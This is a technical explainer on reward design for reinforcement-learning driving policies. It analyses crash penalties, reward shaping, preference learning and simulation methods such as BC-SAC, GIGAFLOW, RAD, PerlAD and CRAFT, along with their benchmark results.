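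In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the accident probability *p* is one in a billion and ordinary trips score between −1 and 1. The penalty *r* for an accident must then be far larger than 1/*p*, or extra successful overtaking could add more to a policy's average score than accidents subtract from it. With such a penalty, the variance of the score is about *pr*², which is even larger than *r*. Engineers often reduce noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, from each score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is not enough because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They also argue that any algorithm that learns from sampled trips needs an average of 1/*p* trips to encounter one accident. They therefore enforce safety with hard constraints outside the learned part of the system.

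A simulator can reduce the noise by making dangerous situations more common. If crashes become a thousand times as frequent and the designer divides the penalty for each crash by a thousand, the average penalty stays the same and the variance falls to about a thousandth. However, the designer must know how common those situations are on real roads, and an error in that estimate changes how heavily crashes count against the other terms in the reward.

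Driving much further also helps. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the GigaFlow training system simulates 1.6 billion km of driving in ten days. At one crash per 800,000 km, that distance would include about 2,000 crashes, enough to estimate a fixed policy's crash rate to within a few percent. At the US rate of one death per 91 million miles, it would include only about 11 deaths. The 2016 argument is therefore weaker for ordinary crashes but still holds for fatal ones, especially because the policy keeps changing during training.

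### What published rewards tolerated

Many researchers kept crash penalties small enough for a system to learn from, but too small to rule out very bad driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, mostly by writing to their authors for missing information.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight sanity checks for a reward function. Four reveal definite faults: the reward gives credit for a style of driving instead of for results, ranks two trips in an order that people would reject, tolerates too much risk, or contains a loophole that a policy has learned to exploit. The other four reveal warning signs that the designer may have left out an outcome that matters, counted one twice, tuned the reward by trial and error until the policy looked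 good, or described the training problem incompletely. All eight research groups that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards contained enough information for the comparison, and seven of those scored the crash higher. The table gives the totals Knox and colleagues calculated for five of the nine.

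| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, city driving (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout driving (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving from camera images (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

CARLA's reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so the penalty for wrecking the car equalled the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash halfway through a trip lost points mainly because it ended the trip.

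Two rewards scored the parked car higher, so for these Knox and colleagues could work out how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability *q* of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = q × G(completed) + (1 − q) × G(crash)

kilometres per crash = (q / (1 − q) + 0.5) × trip length

G is the total reward for a trip, and the 0.5 counts the half trip before the crash. For the intersection reward, *q* is 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so a policy breaks even at one crash every 0.11 km. Under the other reward, the strictest of the nine, it breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km. That is still 2,000 times the crash rate in the paper's rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

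The comparison is unfair in some ways, but these can't account for a factor of 2,000. One of the seven rewards that scored the crash higher was for a racing game, and kilometres are hard to count on a task that covers only 20 metres. The human figures also include only crashes reported to the police. The designers also had a practical reason to keep the penalty low, since a heavy one can teach an unskilled policy to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or raising the penalty in steps until it reaches its true value.

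They also propose stating every outcome in money, so that a designer doesn't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar, a reward that counted only travel and deaths would break even at one death per 11.6 million km, about 13 times the current US death rate. Part of the problem is that the break-even point is measured against a parked car, whereas most passengers would otherwise travel with a human driver. It is probably better to derive the penalty from the crash rate that society will accept.

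Someone still has to do these checks by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general framework for validating a driving reward, and considered it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behavior in a task as complex as driving.

### Waiting at green lights

Reward shaping means adding points for behavior that usually leads to good results, such as staying near the middle of the lane. It gives the policy feedback at every step instead of only at the end of the trip. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed used it, and none of the eight they studied closely showed that its shaping was harmless.

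In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) documented one way shaping goes wrong. They trained policies in CARLA with the reward from Roach, the simulator-trained expert whose driving other policies copy. At each step, this reward gives the car points for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a waiting car collects points continuously. Some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green, because the next red light would bring more easy points. Many eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

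Jaeger and colleagues replaced the many separate terms with one based on progress along the route:

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor *p* is 1 unless the car is breaking a lesser rule, such as a speed limit. It then falls below 1 and reduces the reward. A collision ends the run, and *T* takes away one more point. Since a route is worth at most 100 points, a car can't earn more by waiting.

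The algorithm updates the policy from batches of examples. With batches of 256, the driving score was 34 with the shaped reward and 21 with the simpler one. With batches of 1,024, the simpler reward's score rose to 38, but the shaped reward's fell to 2 because the policy barely drove on many routes. After 300 million training steps, the policy with the simpler reward scored 64, and its rate of pedestrian collisions was 0.01, compared with 0.45 for Roach. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it received information about the coming test situations that no real car would have.

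This reward also fails the test of the crash and the parked car, because a car that crashes halfway through the route scores 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car scores 0. Jaeger's group kept *T* small on purpose, so that an unskilled policy would not learn to avoid driving. The reward works for training because a crash forfeits the rest of the route, but it can't show whether the finished policy is safe enough to use.

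Shaping can be made harmless. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a designer can add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policy is best. Φ is any score for a situation, *s* is the situation now, *s′* is the next one and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is lower near pedestrians, the car loses points as it approaches one and gets them back as it moves away, apart from the effect of discounting. Over a whole trip the additions cancel out except for a term that depends on where the trip started. This speeds up learning, but it can't make a lenient reward strict. If a close pass frightens a cyclist, that is a harm in itself and needs a penalty that the car can't earn back.

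### Penalties for closeness and for breaking rules

Lasting penalties for near misses reduce the noise from rare crashes. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so the algorithm gets useful feedback from many more trips. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for a short time to collision and for a pedestrian inside a safety buffer, along with rewards for keeping a safe time gap to the car in front.

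As a side effect, the policy learns to keep its distance even when that is not the safest choice. It may refuse to merge, or move into the oncoming lane to get away from a parked van. Rewarding distance instead of penalising closeness can be worse. One reward function that Knox and colleagues examined gave the car as many as 0.75 points every tenth of a second for being far from other vehicles. A car parked on an empty street for six minutes could collect 2,700 points, compared with 100 for reaching its destination. Only a larger penalty for standing still kept the car from gaining by parking.

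Designers can also make the collision penalty increase with speed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) multiplies the penalty by 1 + 0.1*v*, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. The penalty at 60 mph is then about 1.6 times the penalty at 30 mph, although the car has four times the kinetic energy. This favors braking before an unavoidable crash, but understates the benefit of braking.

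Rule violations are easy to detect in a simulator, but a fixed penalty can rule out a sensible exception. CIRL's reward subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 points for each step spent overlapping the oncoming lane. At ten steps a second, a car that swerves into an empty oncoming lane for one second loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. The collision also ends the trip, so the swerve scores higher only if the reward from the rest of the trip makes up the difference. In the CaRL reward, breaking a lesser rule only reduces the reward for progress, so the policy can still break one to avoid a crash.

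Rules can also conflict with other aims. For example, a penalty for holding up traffic can discourage a car from waiting for a stopped school bus. And many designers tolerate small violations. *Pictura* (2026) penalises speeding only when the car exceeds the limit by more than 2 metres per second (about 4.5 mph), so a car doing 34 mph in a 30 mph zone gets no speeding penalty.

### Learning the reward from people

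Inverse reinforcement learning, Abbeel and Ng's approach, infers the reward from human driving, but recorded driving provides little evidence of how much drivers value avoiding a crash. Suppose a driver loses two seconds by slowing beside a parked van. If she thinks this prevents a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone, she values avoiding the collision at two million seconds or more, about 23 days. If she puts the chance at one in 100,000, the minimum is only 2.3 days. The recording shows that she slowed but not how likely she thought a collision was, so the algorithm can't separate that estimate from the value she places on avoiding one.

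Knox and colleagues object more broadly that nobody can check an inferred reward against the true reward, which is unknown. They consider it unacceptable to trust an inferred reward blindly in a car, and recommend putting it through the same sanity checks.

*SPACeR* (2025) brings human driving into the reward more directly, using a model of human driving to reward the learner for acting as people do. This addresses the risk that a policy trained only among copies of itself becomes unpredictable to human drivers. But like BC-SAC, the method is limited by gaps in the recordings.

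Preference-based methods ask people which of two trips is better. In a standard model, the chance that a person prefers trip A to trip B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

and the algorithm chooses rewards R that fit the answers. Comparing trips is easier than assigning points to them. But almost everyone prefers a delay to a crash, so the answers establish the order much better than the size of the difference.

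Suppose 88% of people prefer arriving on time to arriving ten minutes late, and 99.9% prefer arriving late to crashing. The formula scores arriving late 2 points below arriving on time, and crashing 6.9 points below arriving late. A policy trained on this reward would accept a crash risk of up to 22% to avoid being ten minutes late, since 2 divided by 8.9 is 0.22. These percentages are invented, but the problem arises whenever people compare only guaranteed outcomes. The designer also needs to ask people about risks, such as whether a ten-minute delay is better than a one-in-a-million chance of a crash.

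A policy can also exploit a reward based on human ratings. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a benchmark in which people rated up to three paths per scene. The standard score compares the policy's path with the rated ones only at three and five seconds, so the path can deviate at other times without losing points. The score also counts only the best match, so the policy can specialise in whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. For training, the researchers checked every second from one to five and replaced the best match with an average weighted by the human ratings. They kept the standard score for the final evaluation.

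Other methods skip the separate reward and adjust the policy directly from preferred and rejected trips. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DriveDPO, which chooses the preferred trip by combining similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores, because a path can look human and still be unsafe.

### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

The survey by Yang and colleagues shows how varied rewards have become. Some systems use learned models to score driving, including models that interpret both images and text. Others use a world model to evaluate an action, or compare a path with slightly different alternatives. IRL-VLA has inverse reinforcement learning in its name, but its reward model is trained to reproduce a rule-based benchmark score.

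Many researchers use such scores directly as rewards. NAVSIM's score, for example, combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. nuPlan's score is similar and drops to zero if the car causes a collision. Training on such a score can still favour a policy that crashes, because it maximises the average over many scenes. Suppose one policy scores 90 in every scene and never crashes, while another scores 92 when it doesn't crash and zero when it does. The second has the higher average as long as it crashes in fewer than one scene in 46. A nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, so the second policy could crash about every 12 minutes and still have the higher average.

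Yang and colleagues warn that designers usually set the weights in combined rewards by hand, and that a policy can raise its total reward by exploiting an easy component. They recommend examining each component separately.

Another group of systems follows GigaFlow and trains by self-play, in which many copies of the policy drive alongside one another. The designers give each simulated driver different reward weights and include those weights in the policy's input, so a single network learns both reckless and careful styles. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the basic collision penalty varies between 0 and 3 during training. When using the trained policy, the designers fix the penalty at 3.0 as part of a "careful-driver" setting.

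This produces varied traffic without anyone having to script it, but it doesn't settle how heavily a crash should count against progress. Someone still chose the range whose top is the careful setting, and a penalty of 3 can only be judged against the points for progress. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* points out that designers must now choose the range of weights instead of the reward itself. It also tested self-play policies trained with two fixed rewards, one simple and one complex. Both had few at-fault collisions when driving among their own copies, but neither coped well when the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. A stricter penalty would not necessarily have helped, because a policy can learn to avoid only the crashes that occur in its training traffic.

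## Reinforcement learning in simulation, anchored to human driving

A policy trained only by imitation is poorly prepared for rare dangers, while one trained only on reward can drive unnaturally or in ways its designers never intended. Many developers therefore combine the two, using demonstrations to teach the policy how people normally drive and reward to teach it what to do in situations the recordings rarely contain.

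Near an accident, a small change in the situation can abruptly change the right action. *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car turning left while a truck hides an oncoming car. The turn is safe if the oncoming car is slow, but if it is slightly faster, the turning car has to stop. Neural networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so they handle such abrupt changes badly. Cao and colleagues trained separate policies to imitate different driving styles, such as timid and aggressive, and used reinforcement learning only to choose between them every few steps. Choosing between a few styles needs far less exploration than trying every combination of steering and throttle, but the car can't learn an emergency manoeuvre that none of the styles contains. Later methods train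 a single policy on demonstrations and reward together.

### How Waymo's BC-SAC works

The best-documented early example with a large amount of real driving is BC-SAC, short for behavior-cloned soft actor-critic. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, developed it at Waymo and Google. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] + λ × (average of log π(a | s) over the recordings)

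The first part is the expected discounted reward from simulated driving. The second is the behavior cloning loss with its sign reversed, so it is high when the policy gives a high probability to what the human did. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. The method is plain reinforcement learning when λ is zero and close to plain behavior cloning when λ is very large.

The imitation part gives direct guidance only in situations that occur in the recordings. If the simulated car drifts outside those situations, the reward largely determines what the policy learns. This is how the method addresses covariate shift.

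The reinforcement learning part of the objective uses soft actor-critic. One network, the critic, estimates the total future reward that would follow each action. The policy learns to favor actions with high estimates, and a small bonus for randomness keeps it exploring. Lu and colleagues alternated between the two parts of the objective, with eight reinforcement learning updates for every imitation update.

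Their reward contains only two terms:

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

R_off-road = b − 1, limited to the range from −2 to 0

Here *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and *b* is how far the car is inside the edge of the road, with negative values when the car is off the road. Passing a parked van at 60 centimetres scores −0.4 at each step, and touching it scores −1. A car one metre off the road scores −2. The penalty per step for leaving the road can therefore be twice the penalty for hitting another vehicle, and neither depends on speed.

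This crude reward would describe safe driving poorly on its own. Lu and colleagues could keep it simple because the policy learns most other driving behavior through imitation, including stopping at red lights, which the reward doesn't cover. They also tried a simpler version that subtracts one point for a collision or road departure and nothing otherwise. The graded version led to fewer failures, probably because it gives the policy a signal before contact.

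The discount factor is 0.92, so future rewards and penalties lose weight fairly quickly. If the simulated car acts 15 times a second, the rate at which the recordings were sampled, a collision counts at 29% of its full weight when it is one second away and 8% when it is two seconds away. The car would therefore have to learn mostly from the demonstrations to slow down well before it reaches a parked van.

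The demonstrations came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. Most scenes were uneventful. To find difficult ones, the researchers used a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's own planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the scene in simulation. People had labelled about 86,000 examples to train this classifier. All four methods in the study did best overall when trained on the 10% of scenes the classifier rated most difficult.

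During training and testing, other road users followed their recorded movements, a method called log replay. Lu and colleagues accepted this because the imitation term keeps the car near its recorded path, where the replayed traffic still makes sense. The short scenes also limit how far the car can drift from the recording.

### What the 38% reduction covers

Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with behavior cloning alone, soft actor-critic alone, and model-based generative adversarial imitation learning (MGAIL). In MGAIL, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's driving from human driving, and the policy learns to make the two harder to tell apart. This training is closed-loop, so the policy practices in situations its own actions lead to, but it receives no explicit penalty for collisions.

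The table shows the policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A scene counts as a failure if the car touches anything or leaves the road. Route progress compares how far the policy drove with how far the human drove in the same scene.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, hardest 50% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
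| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's main claim is that BC-SAC reduces failures by more than 38%. This figure matches the drop from MGAIL's 4.21% failure rate to BC-SAC's 2.59% on the hardest 1% of scenes. That test set has about 1,200 scenes, so BC-SAC failed in roughly 20 fewer of them. Its failure rate was also 55% lower than that of plain cloning and 40% lower than that of reinforcement learning alone.

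On the full range of scenes, BC-SAC failed about 15% more often than MGAIL. That difference is about as large as the variation between repeated training runs, so it may be partly chance, but the result doesn't show a 38% improvement in everyday driving. Easy scenes are far more common than hard ones, so a fleet's total failures would depend mainly on how it handles easy scenes. A developer might still prefer BC-SAC if the hard scenes are the ones where people get badly hurt. The test doesn't show whether they are, because a scraped mirror and a fatal collision each count as one failure.

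The columns for all scenes and for the hardest half draw on different collections of recordings. This is how every method could fail more often on all scenes than on the hardest half, which should be impossible if the first set contained the second.

None of the policies was close to safe enough for real roads. A failure in 2.81% of ten-second scenes works out to about one every six minutes. Some of those failures are artefacts of log replay, but even if two-thirds were, a real failure would still occur about every 18 minutes.

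The gain from adding reward to imitation is clearest in individual scenes. In one, a pedestrian gets out of a double-parked car. The MGAIL policy hits the pedestrian, while BC-SAC leaves enough room. MGAIL's driving there was probably realistic in most respects, and a method that measures only resemblance to human driving barely penalizes a small error in clearance.

### The trade between safety and progress

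BC-SAC made fewer driving errors than MGAIL, but other cars hit it more often. Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures from difficult scenes by type, 40 for each policy.

| Type of failure | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped something with the side of the car | 8 | 16 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Left the road | 2 | 8 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 1 | 2 |
| Moved into another lane and collided | 7 | 0 |
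| A replayed vehicle hit the car | 15 | 6 |

The difference in route progress may explain this. At a steady 30 mph, a human covers 134 metres in ten seconds, and a policy that makes 88% of that progress finishes about 17 metres behind. If a replayed car was following 20 metres behind, only about 3 metres of the gap are left. A policy that makes 71% of the progress falls 39 metres behind, by which time the replayed car has hit it, though most real drivers would have slowed down.

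If the sampled failures are typical, BC-SAC's advantage is larger than the headline figure. Excluding cases where replayed traffic hit the policy's car would lower BC-SAC's failure rate on the hardest scenes from 2.59% to about 1.6%, and MGAIL's from 4.21% to about 3.6%, making BC-SAC's rate about 55% lower. This estimate is rough because the sample mixes scenes from the hardest 1% and the hardest 10%. It is also too generous in treating every rear-end collision as an artefact. In another of the paper's examples, a car hits the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone from behind after it slows down in the middle of an intersection, and a human driver who did that on a real street would share the blame.

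The car loses progress because the reward only subtracts points and gives none for moving forward, so only the demonstrations keep the car moving. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations made nearly 30% less progress than the human and drove less naturally, with more swerves and abrupt acceleration. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car got significantly further with no major loss of safety, but a large reward made the results worse. They had to find the right size by trial and error, as they did with λ.

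A driving policy's safety figure therefore means little without a progress figure. A developer can usually reduce collisions by making the car hesitant, but this may cause other harm by blocking traffic or frustrating drivers into overtaking. Log replay complicates the comparison because it penalizes hesitation too harshly. In reactive traffic, BC-SAC might have had fewer collisions, but an overly timid policy would also have been harder to notice. Lu and colleagues named two next steps, using reactive traffic and making safety an explicit constraint instead of one term in a sum.

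### Self-play without human drivers

If a simulator can supply enough experience, human demonstrations may not be necessary. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy entirely by self-play in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without any human driving data. Every simulated driver is a copy of the policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does, and the cars respond to one another without hand-written rules.

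The method depends on very large-scale simulation. A single computer with eight graphics processors simulated 42 years of driving per hour. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives a training time of ten days, which at that rate would come to about 10,000 years of driving. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, roughly 10,000 times the mileage of Waymo's demonstrations for BC-SAC.

According to *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, the finished policy beat the best earlier results on three separate driving benchmarks. It also did so in recorded scenes with human drivers, although it had never trained on any. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, or around 2.8 million km at the average training speed of about 18 km/h.

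This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to avoid collisions without copying anyone. But the rate of one incident every 17.5 years comes from simulation and may not hold on a real road. The simulation lacks dangerous human habits unless self-play happens to produce them. Human drivers also follow conventions that a group of copies of one policy has no reason to discover. For example, the copies might settle on letting the car with the shorter queue behind it go first at a narrow gap, which could work well among themselves but confuse human drivers. *SPACeR* rewards a learner for driving as people do, which is meant to reduce this risk.

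Attempts to build on GIGAFLOW show that results depend heavily on scale and design. Sisask et al. trained self-play policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one on the road. In August 2026, they reported that their policies fell short of the GIGAFLOW-trained policy on two benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. The policies exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. They did get through intersections without collisions in purpose-built tests, and they almost always turned from the correct lane. The single map and smaller scale may explain much of the gap, so these results don't refute the earlier ones. But relying too heavily on cooperation is an expected weakness in a policy trained only with copies of itself.

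A small amount of human driving data can help, at least when the simulated roads lack variety. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested self-play policies among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. With 100 training maps and no human data, the policy caused a collision in 28.9% of tests. Anchoring it to 30 minutes of human driving lowered the rate to 16.8%, while three hours lowered it only to 21.8%.

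More maps made a larger difference. Without any human data, the rate of at-fault collisions was 42.8% with 10 maps, 5.8% with 1,000 and 3.2% with 10,000. The benefit had levelled off by 50,000 maps, when the rate was 3.8%. Training on varied roads can apparently replace much of what demonstrations would teach a policy about avoiding collisions. But the policy can't learn from maps how people in a particular city merge or give way, which is a better reason for keeping some human data.

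### Post-training in rebuilt streets: RAD

Developers usually train policies that drive from camera images by imitation first, then refine them in a stage called post-training. Yang and colleagues describe a common form of post-training, in which the policy learns from a new signal, such as a reward, and is penalized for moving too far from the imitation-trained version.

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a driving policy this way in streets reconstructed with Gaussian splatting. The researchers, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese supplier Horizon Robotics, believe they were the first to use reinforcement learning to train an end-to-end driving policy in such realistic scenes. Their training has three stages.

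The network first learns to locate lanes, signals and other road users in camera images. It then learns to imitate expert drivers, because reinforcement learning on an untrained policy would be unstable. In the last stage, the policy drives in reconstructions of risky, crowded scenes, and training alternates between reinforcement learning on these simulated drives and imitation of real drives. The parts of the network that locate lanes and road users stay fixed during this stage.

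The reward consists of four penalties, for hitting a moving object, hitting a stationary one, straying too far from the human driver's path and deviating too far from the human driver's heading. Any of these events ends the run, because the rebuilt images usually become noisy afterwards.

A collision often results from something the policy did a second or two earlier, so the algorithm has to pass the blame back. At each step it calculates how much better or worse things went than expected:

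δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V is a learned estimate of the future reward from a given situation. The score for the action at step *t* then adds up the surprises that followed it, with later ones counting for less:

Aₜ = δₜ + cδₜ₊₁ + c²δₜ₊₂ + …

When *c* is 0.9, a completely unexpected penalty of 1 point three steps later lowers the earlier action's score by 0.73. The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes actions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. It also limits how far the policy can change in one update.

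RAD scores steering and speed separately. The penalty for hitting a moving object affects only the speed score, while the other three penalties affect only the steering score. This speeds up learning because the algorithm has fewer combinations to sort out. It also means that the moving-object penalty trains the car to brake for a pedestrian but not to steer around one. The limits on straying from the human's path also discourage wide swerves.

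In rebuilt scenes that it had not trained in, RAD's collision rate was about a third of the rate for policies trained by imitation. This evidence has two weaknesses. Other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever RAD did, so it got no practice at influencing them. RAD had also trained on rebuilt images in its last stage, whereas a policy trained only on real recordings would first encounter the blurs and gaps of rebuilt images in the test. Some of the threefold difference could therefore come from familiarity with the images. A similar doubt applies to the post-training results in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*.

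### Trying out speeds without drawing images: PerlAD

Rendering a new image for every action is slow and takes a lot of computation. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking each camera image from a stored dataset and simulating only the next two seconds, as boxes moving on a map. The policy plans a path and a speed from the image. A learned model then predicts how nearby road users would respond to that plan, and the program scores the outcome.

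PerlAD learns the path mainly by imitation, because a smooth path is hard to discover by trial and error, and learns the speed by reinforcement. For each scene, the program samples 32 speeds from 13 levels between 0 and 12 metres per second. The penalty is 50 points for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for hitting a vehicle or crossing a double solid line, and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. The program also receives a small reward for completing the path and a penalty for ending up far from where the expert in the dataset went.

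Each speed's score is then compared with the others from the same scene:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 32 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 32 rewards)

This removes the need for a separate network to estimate future reward. But it also means that a scene where someone could die has no more influence on training than one where a cone could fall over, unless the designers add that weight in some other way. If the car hits a pedestrian at one of the 32 speeds and the other 31 score zero, the bad speed gets a normalized score of about −5.6. It gets the same score if the car hits a traffic cone instead, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The penalties still affect choices within a scene, such as whether to hit the cone or the pedestrian.

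PerlAD's designers tested each part of the method on ten difficult routes in CARLA.

| Training | Collisions per 100 metres | Routes driven successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation for both path and speed | 0.74 | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning for speed | 0.39 | 20% |
| The same, with path and speed trained to fit each other | 0.20 | 40% |
| The same, with traffic that reacts to the plan | 0.09 | 40% |

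Reinforcement learning for speed roughly halved the collision rate. After path and speed had been fitted together, reactive traffic halved it again. The imitation-only policy often collided or never left the starting point, which resembles the inertia problem. Even the best version collided about every 1.1 km, though the routes were chosen to be hard. The comparison shows that one method is better than another in CARLA, but it doesn't measure readiness for real streets.

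In a second test, the researchers removed parts of the reward. With only the penalty for distance from the expert, the car had 0.83 collisions per 100 metres. Adding the collision penalty reduced this to 0.41, and adding the lane penalty as well reduced it to 0.21. With the full reward, which also includes progress, the rate was 0.09. When the researchers removed only the penalty for distance from the expert, the rate rose to 0.31. They think this penalty teaches behavior that the rest of the reward omits, such as obeying traffic signs. On these ten routes, the policy had the fewest collisions when it was trained with both the demonstrations and the explicit penalties.

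A reward for progress also went along with fewer collisions, which seems to contradict BC-SAC's experience. Part of the reason may be that the measure counts collisions per distance driven. A car that stalls covers few metres, so each collision raises its rate more. With ten routes, a handful of collisions could also change the result.

On a benchmark of hidden hazards, PerlAD scored 88 out of 100 in scenes where parked cars block the view, compared with 68 for the next best method. When a vehicle braked suddenly, PerlAD scored 87, slightly below another method's 92.

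Its simulated traffic is still a weak point. The researchers constructed 200 cases in which the car suddenly brakes or changes lane. The predicted traffic ran into the car in 70 of them, compared with 147 and 166 for two alternatives. A policy trained in this traffic could still learn that braking hard is more dangerous than it is. The researchers also found that the benefit of reactive traffic levelled off once about 30% of training examples used it. They attribute the levelling off to the stored images, which can't show what the cameras would see after the car had done something new.

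The demonstrations in this dataset came from an expert program driving in CARLA, so strictly speaking, PerlAD's policy was not anchored to human driving. The method would work the same way with human recordings, but the results might be worse because people drive less consistently than a program.

### Correcting quick estimates with actual driving: CRAFT

PerlAD learns from predicted outcomes, which are plentiful but may be wrong. Letting the policy drive in a full simulator gives better information, but crashes and near misses are rare there, so most of the driving teaches little. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, combine the two sources. They write the true advantage of choosing a plan, meaning how much better it turns out than the policy's average, as

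true advantage = quick estimate + remaining error

The policy drives in CARLA and considers many candidate plans at each point. A simple program estimates the outcome of each plan, assuming that nearby vehicles briefly continue as they are and then slow down. Training raises the probability of plans that score better than the other candidates. The policy carries out only one plan, and if that leads to a collision or traffic violation in CARLA, a separate update corrects for what the estimate missed.

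The estimate doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. Subtracting it makes the remaining signal less noisy as long as

Cov(true, estimate) > ½ Var(estimate)

which means that the estimate has to rise and fall with the truth closely enough. CRAFT doesn't calculate the remaining error exactly, though. It approximates it from collisions and violations, so the training can still be biased if the quick estimate is wrong about something that never ends in either.

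The method also caps how much any one bad event can change the policy, because a single crash could otherwise undo a good deal of useful learning. Chen and colleagues regard the cap as a stabilising feature, and it probably is. But it also means that a rare kind of crash must occur several times before the policy's behavior changes much, so the method corrects common faults more readily than rare and severe ones.

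To keep the policy from drifting, CRAFT penalises differences between it and a "teacher", which starts as a copy of the imitation-trained policy and moves a small step towards the current policy after each update. The anchor to the imitation-trained policy therefore weakens over a long training run.

Chen and colleagues applied CRAFT to three existing policies and tested them on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA, under a modified protocol. They retrained only the part of each policy that chooses between candidate plans or between speeds.

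| Policy | Successful routes before | Successful routes after | Emergency braking, before and after | Merging, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 118 | 124 | 63% → 73% | 46% → 40% |
| MindDrive | 89 | 102 | 50% → 57% | 26% → 38% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 100 | 111 | 57% → 68% | 44% → 40% |

All three policies improved, and CRAFT did better overall than three standard reinforcement learning methods. The gains are modest, between 6 and 13 additional routes. In two of the three policies, emergency braking improved but merging got worse. This may again reflect the trade-off between safety and progress, because a car that brakes more readily is likely to hesitate when merging.

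For SparseDriveV2, the researchers added the parts one at a time. The share of successful routes rose from 45.5% to 46.4% with the teacher alone, to 48.2% with the quick estimates and to 50.5% with the corrections from actual driving. The benchmark's infraction score, which is 1 for a drive without violations, rose from 0.80 to 0.84 over the same steps. Each step added only a few successful routes, and the main results come from single runs. Repeated tests of other policies varied by less than one percentage point, but those tests repeated only the driving, and results can vary more when the training is repeated too.

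The improvement also shrank in unfamiliar scenes. When SparseDriveV2 was trained on Bench2Drive and tested on a different CARLA benchmark, its driving score rose by 2.2 points instead of 4.7, and it completed no more routes successfully than before. When it was trained on another set of scenes and tested on Bench2Drive, the score rose by only 0.6. Because the gains fell by more than half between tests in the same simulator, a developer can't assume that they will carry over to real streets. Chen and colleagues call CARLA the "real" closed-loop world in their mathematics only to distinguish it from the quick estimates.

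### Which gains reached a road

The results for BC-SAC, the GIGAFLOW-trained policy, RAD, PerlAD and CRAFT all come from simulation. They support the claim that practice with a reward reduces collisions in simulated traffic across quite different policies and simulators. Because of the sim-to-real gap, they can't show how large the reduction would be on real roads.

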